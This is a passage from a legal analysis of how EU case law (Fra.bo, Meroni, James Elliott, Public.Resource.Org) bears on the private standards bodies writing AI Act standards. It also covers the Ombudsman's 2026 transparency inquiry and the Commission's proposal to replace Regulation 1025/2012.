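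Article 34 also covers only goods, which the Court defines as products that have a monetary value and can be traded, a definition that includes electricity. AI inside a lift or a medical device forms part of a good. Recruitment software that employers use online for a monthly fee looks more like a service, which comes under Article 56 TFEU. According to the guide, the Court may examine a measure under both freedoms if it affects both goods and services.

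Being a service provider could help the company. The Court has applied the freedom to provide services to private associations since *Walrave* in 1974, so a claim against CEN under Article 56 would not depend on the disputed reading of *Fra.bo*. The company would still have to show that CEN's voluntary standards regulate services collectively, as the cycling federation's rules did in *Walrave*. The problem of harmonisation would also remain.

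### Later treatment and people harmed by AI systems

The Commission's guide describes *Fra.bo* as a case in which Article 34 applied "horizontally" to a private certification body, but adds that the article generally does not cover purely private measures. Cuccuru thinks the judgment gives too little basis for applying the rules on free movement of goods to private conduct. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen read it more broadly, alongside *Schmitt* and *James Elliott* (2016), which concerned the legal status of harmonised standards. However, only *Fra.bo* of these three rulings applied Article 34 to a private body, and CEN was not the defendant in any of them.

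Article 34 protects trade, so it offers little to a job applicant whom a biased system has rejected. If the system complied with a weak standard, the applicant would object that the standard required too little. But a weak standard does not keep products out of the market, and a successful challenge under Article 34 would usually remove or loosen a requirement. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, argue that technical standards cannot certify respect for fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and a court has to determine them. If so, the applicant has a better claim against the employer under discrimination law.

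*Schmitt* comes closer to helping such people. Elisabeth Schmitt had breast implants from PIP, a French manufacturer that had secretly filled some of its implants with industrial silicone. PIP went bankrupt, so she sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had checked its quality system. TÜV had visited the factory eight times, always by appointment, and had never examined the implants or the business records. The Court of Justice held that EU law did not generally require it to examine either. But the Court also held that a notified body must act with due diligence and respond to evidence that a product may not comply, and that its involvement is meant to protect patients.

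The Court left the question of whether patients can claim damages to national law. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because it had not been shown that TÜV knew or should have known of the fraud before she received her implants. Five months earlier, a court in Toulon had held TÜV liable in an action by more than 20,000 women, and TÜV appealed.

In *Schmitt*, the Court interpreted the old medical devices directive, but a similar duty could apply to notified bodies under the AI Act. That duty would not help the rejected applicant, because providers of recruitment systems assess their own products without a notified body. The ruling also does not address the liability of the organisation that wrote the standard.

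## How the ruling is used in the AI Act debate, and what oversight exists

### Fra.bo and the Meroni dilemma

A few months after the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) cited *Fra.bo* in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* when they warned about the bodies that would write the Act's standards. They called CEN and CENELEC arguably the most important actors in the draft Act, although its text mentioned neither. They expected providers to follow harmonised standards in practice, so they thought these bodies would probably do the real rule-making.

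Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warn that the AI Act "might plant a constitutional bomb" under the EU's system of product law. They note that even technical safety standards involve value judgements, such as how much risk is acceptable, and that the Act adds judgements about fundamental rights. They read *Fra.bo* as a sign that the Court is slowly recognising that private bodies which in effect make rules cannot escape judicial scrutiny. But the New Approach relies on treating standards bodies as private and outside that scrutiny. If courts start to review them as rule-makers, the system risks being an unlawful delegation of the Commission's powers under the *Meroni* doctrine.

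*Meroni* (1958) concerned the European Coal and Steel Community, whose executive had let two private-law agencies run a scheme for scrap metal. The Court held that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it can supervise, not wide discretion to make policy. It also objected that the agencies escaped duties that bound the executive, such as giving reasons for decisions. Judicial review of CEN would therefore solve only part of the problem. A court could require CEN to explain a standard, but CEN would still decide, for example, how much bias is acceptable in recruitment software. If standards are purely private, there is no delegation, but nobody has to answer for rules that most providers follow in practice.

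*Fra.bo* supports this argument only in part. DVGW had no request from the Commission, and its standard did not support any EU product law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius themselves note that the judges did not fully adopt the reasoning of the Advocate General, who was more concerned about the transfer of public rule-making to private bodies. Judicial review under the free movement rules also does not imply that anyone has delegated public power. In *Walrave*, the Court applied the Treaty to a cycling federation that made its rules on its own initiative. A court could apply Article 34 to CEN because of CEN's effect on trade, without finding that CEN exercises the Commission's powers. The delegation problem comes from the Commission's request and the legal effect of citation, and it would exist without *Fra.bo*.

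Some recent critics use other arguments to reach similar conclusions. Tretow (2026) starts from the Commission's duty to check a standard before citing it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that the process for making AI standards was neither open nor accountable. According to the Commission's summary, the complaint relied on two other judgments, *James Elliott* and *Public.Resource.Org*.

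### James Elliott and Public.Resource.Org

*James Elliott* (C-613/14, 27 October 2016) began as a contract dispute in Ireland, in which a builder sued its supplier over crushed stone that had damaged a new building. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it, and that the Court can therefore interpret it. The Court relied on the fact that the Commission requests the standard, monitors the work and decides whether to publish the reference.

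This reasoning may resolve the *Meroni* dilemma, but only if the Commission actually keeps control. CEN then has no independent public power, and the Commission is accountable for the result.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor standardisation in detail and check the final drafts. But it also said that it may not interfere with the technical substance as long as the procedure and the content comply with the law. It listed several improvements made since *James Elliott*, including guidance for its officials, a new template for requests, and the publication of references in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. It also listed its handbook on standardisation, the Vademecum, but the version it cites dates from 2015, the year before the judgment.

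The Commission supervises the AI standards more closely than most other standards. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that oversees compliance with the Act. The Commission often relies on outside consultants to assess standards, but for AI it decided to use its own staff. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together.

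The officials used a checklist designed for the consultants. Under the checklist, a standard should, among other things, leave no room for arbitrary choices, contain reproducible tests and avoid interpreting legal requirements. These criteria are hard to reconcile when the law is vague. A standard that sets a level of "acceptable" risk interprets the Act, whereas one that sets no level, like the draft on risk management, leaves the choice to the provider. Under the checklist, requirements should also apply to the product, not to the company's competence or resources. This criterion suits standards for physical products, such as lawnmowers, better than standards for quality management systems, which concern how a company is run.

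*Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 5 March 2024) concerned access to finished standards. Two campaign groups had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests, and the General Court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards form part of EU law and people must be able to find out what the law is. It did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards.

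The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. By that reasoning, it must now disclose EN 18286, the AI standard on quality management.

*James Elliott* and *Public.Resource.Org* make the Commission responsible for harmonised standards because these have become part of EU law. In *Fra.bo*, DVGW's standard W 534 had not become EU law, but DVGW itself was accountable for the effect of its activities on the market. *Public.Resource.Org* helps someone who wants to read a standard, and *James Elliott* allows a national court to ask what it means. Neither gives an excluded manufacturer a claim against the standards body, whereas the Düsseldorf court ordered DVGW to pay damages.

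The two approaches are also hard to combine. In *Fra.bo*, the Court looked at DVGW's own power over the market because Germany did not control the association. Stronger Commission control over CEN would be a better answer to *Meroni*, but it would also make CEN less like DVGW.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions and cannot issue binding orders. CEN and CENELEC are private associations outside her mandate, so Corporate Europe Observatory filed its complaint against the Commission.

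The group had already tried to find out who was writing the AI standards. In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) told it that JTC 21's membership list and meeting minutes were on an internal online platform. The Commission said the public could not see them for reasons of data protection and copyright, but anyone could register with a national standards body and ask to take part. In May the group formally requested the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission answered in August that the responsible department did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations.

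The Commission's later reply to the Ombudsman makes this answer look rather formal. Five officials in the AI Office unit and a few of their colleagues elsewhere in the Commission have access to JTC 21's folders on the platform. But the Commission could not fully answer the group's question from the platform, because it shows only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs or pays that person.

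Corporate Europe Observatory filed its complaint in July 2025. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and to make consultants disclose their clients. It also asked for public minutes and working documents, and a better balance of interests on the committee. It proposed rules similar to those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise on policy and legislation.

The Commission rejected most of this in its reply of February 2026. It argued that a standard has no legal effect before it is cited, so drafts, minutes and agendas are not part of EU law and *Public.Resource.Org* does not apply to them. It also argued that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, but the Commission said that applying such a rule to JTC 21 would exclude companies that develop AI and deprive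 it of expertise it needs.

The last objection answers only part of the complaint. A company can disclose its interest in a standard and still help to write it. The Commission's only comment on disclosure was that someone would have to assess its effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at that stage. Her letter of 30 April 2026, published in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), pointed out that the argument based on *Public.Resource.Org* had a gap, because the Court had ruled on finished and approved standards but had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. The Court found that the legal status of finished standards justified disclosure, which does not rule out another public interest in seeing how a standard was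 developed, particularly if it affects fundamental rights.

The Commission had also pointed to the public enquiry on each draft. Outsiders can try to influence the text through the enquiry, but they do not learn from it which companies proposed a clause or why the committee rejected an alternative.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the official summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and that it subjected their standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approving them. She also noted its efforts to increase civil society participation.

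The European Ombudsman nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office's news item, published two days later, was titled *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission does not have to follow the suggestions, and CEN and CENELEC were not parties to the inquiry.

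The decision supports the Commission's claim that it has real control over the AI standards. It does not settle whether that control satisfies *Meroni*, which is a question for the Court. At the time of the decision, the Commission had cited only one of the requested AI standards, so there was little evidence of how strict its final review is.

### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory and the European Commission also disagree about who writes the standards. The group says that a few large companies dominate the work and that JTC 21 has too many representatives of big technology firms. The Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

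The Commission's figure comes from a questionnaire covering nationality, gender and the interests that experts represent, which JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. The results are on the internal platform, and the Commission's reply includes neither the number of respondents nor a breakdown by category. The Commission holds no official statistics. The committee's list of members also omits their employers, so outsiders who want to count corporate members have to find each expert's employer elsewhere.

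The category of "independents" could explain much of the disagreement. A self-employed consultant may describe herself as independent while several AI companies pay for her time. If she is counted as independent, she adds to the Commission's majority, but a critic would count her as a corporate representative. Publishing the names of the consultants' clients, as the complaint demanded, would help settle the disagreement.

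The number of experts is also an imperfect measure of influence. National standards bodies, not individual experts, vote on the standards. Within the committee, much of the influence depends on who has time to attend meetings and draft text. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small companies, leads the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups, while ECOS, an environmental coalition, mostly just monitors the work.

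The EU funds some of this participation through operating grants, which average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC. The grants cover all their work on standards, not just AI. The Commission concedes that these organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process and a lack of specialist skills. It also defends a central role for industry, because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. That is a reasonable argument for including companies, but it is also why critics want to know which ones are involved.

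### The proposal of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for OpenForum Europe, an organisation that supports open-source software. Her reasons for the reform include uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards, disputes over access to them and the difficulty of keeping up with software.

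One of the main aims of the Commission's proposal is to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission would set clearer deadlines, make wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system and clarify when it may adopt common specifications. Other organisations could also contribute standards where the need is urgent or highly specialised.

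This last change would weaken the exclusive position of CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and therefore one of the stronger arguments for comparing them with DVGW. The underlying problem would remain, since the new organisations might also be private bodies writing rules with legal effects.

Common specifications avoid the delegation problem, because the Commission adopts them itself and the EU courts can review its decision. But the Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to use them for AI and might instead issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that did not meet the Act's requirements.

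The proposal would write the Court's case law on openness into legislation and give the public free access to harmonised standards through dedicated repositories, so readers would no longer have to buy them or request them from the Commission. It would also add transparency and accountability requirements and strengthen the duties of European and national standards bodies to include small companies, civil society, academia and public authorities.

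The proposal would also allow companies to use interim results of standardisation work to help show that they comply with the law. This could undermine the Commission's argument for keeping drafts confidential. The Commission told the Ombudsman that drafts are not part of EU law because they have no legal effect before citation.

The changes that The Brussels Times reports do not include a new way for companies or individuals to challenge the content of a standard. Better access would make faults in a standard easier to find, but a company harmed by one would still depend on the existing, uncertain court actions.

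*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for legal limits on the subjects that standards may cover, and would exclude the definition of ethical values and fundamental rights altogether. BEUC also wanted product laws to be detailed enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation, and proposed that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of its legislative proposals, assess new product laws. These measures address the *Meroni* problem more directly than wider participation does, because they would reduce the discretion of the standards bodies. But they would be difficult to apply to the AI Act, which already relies on standards for requirements such as representative data and human oversight.

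In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), the business association SMEunited warned that the proposal could reduce small companies' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation. SMEunited, SBS and the European Builders Confederation later welcomed the proposal's objectives but called for stronger representation of small companies in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal and may amend it, so Regulation 1025/2012 governs the AI standards for now.
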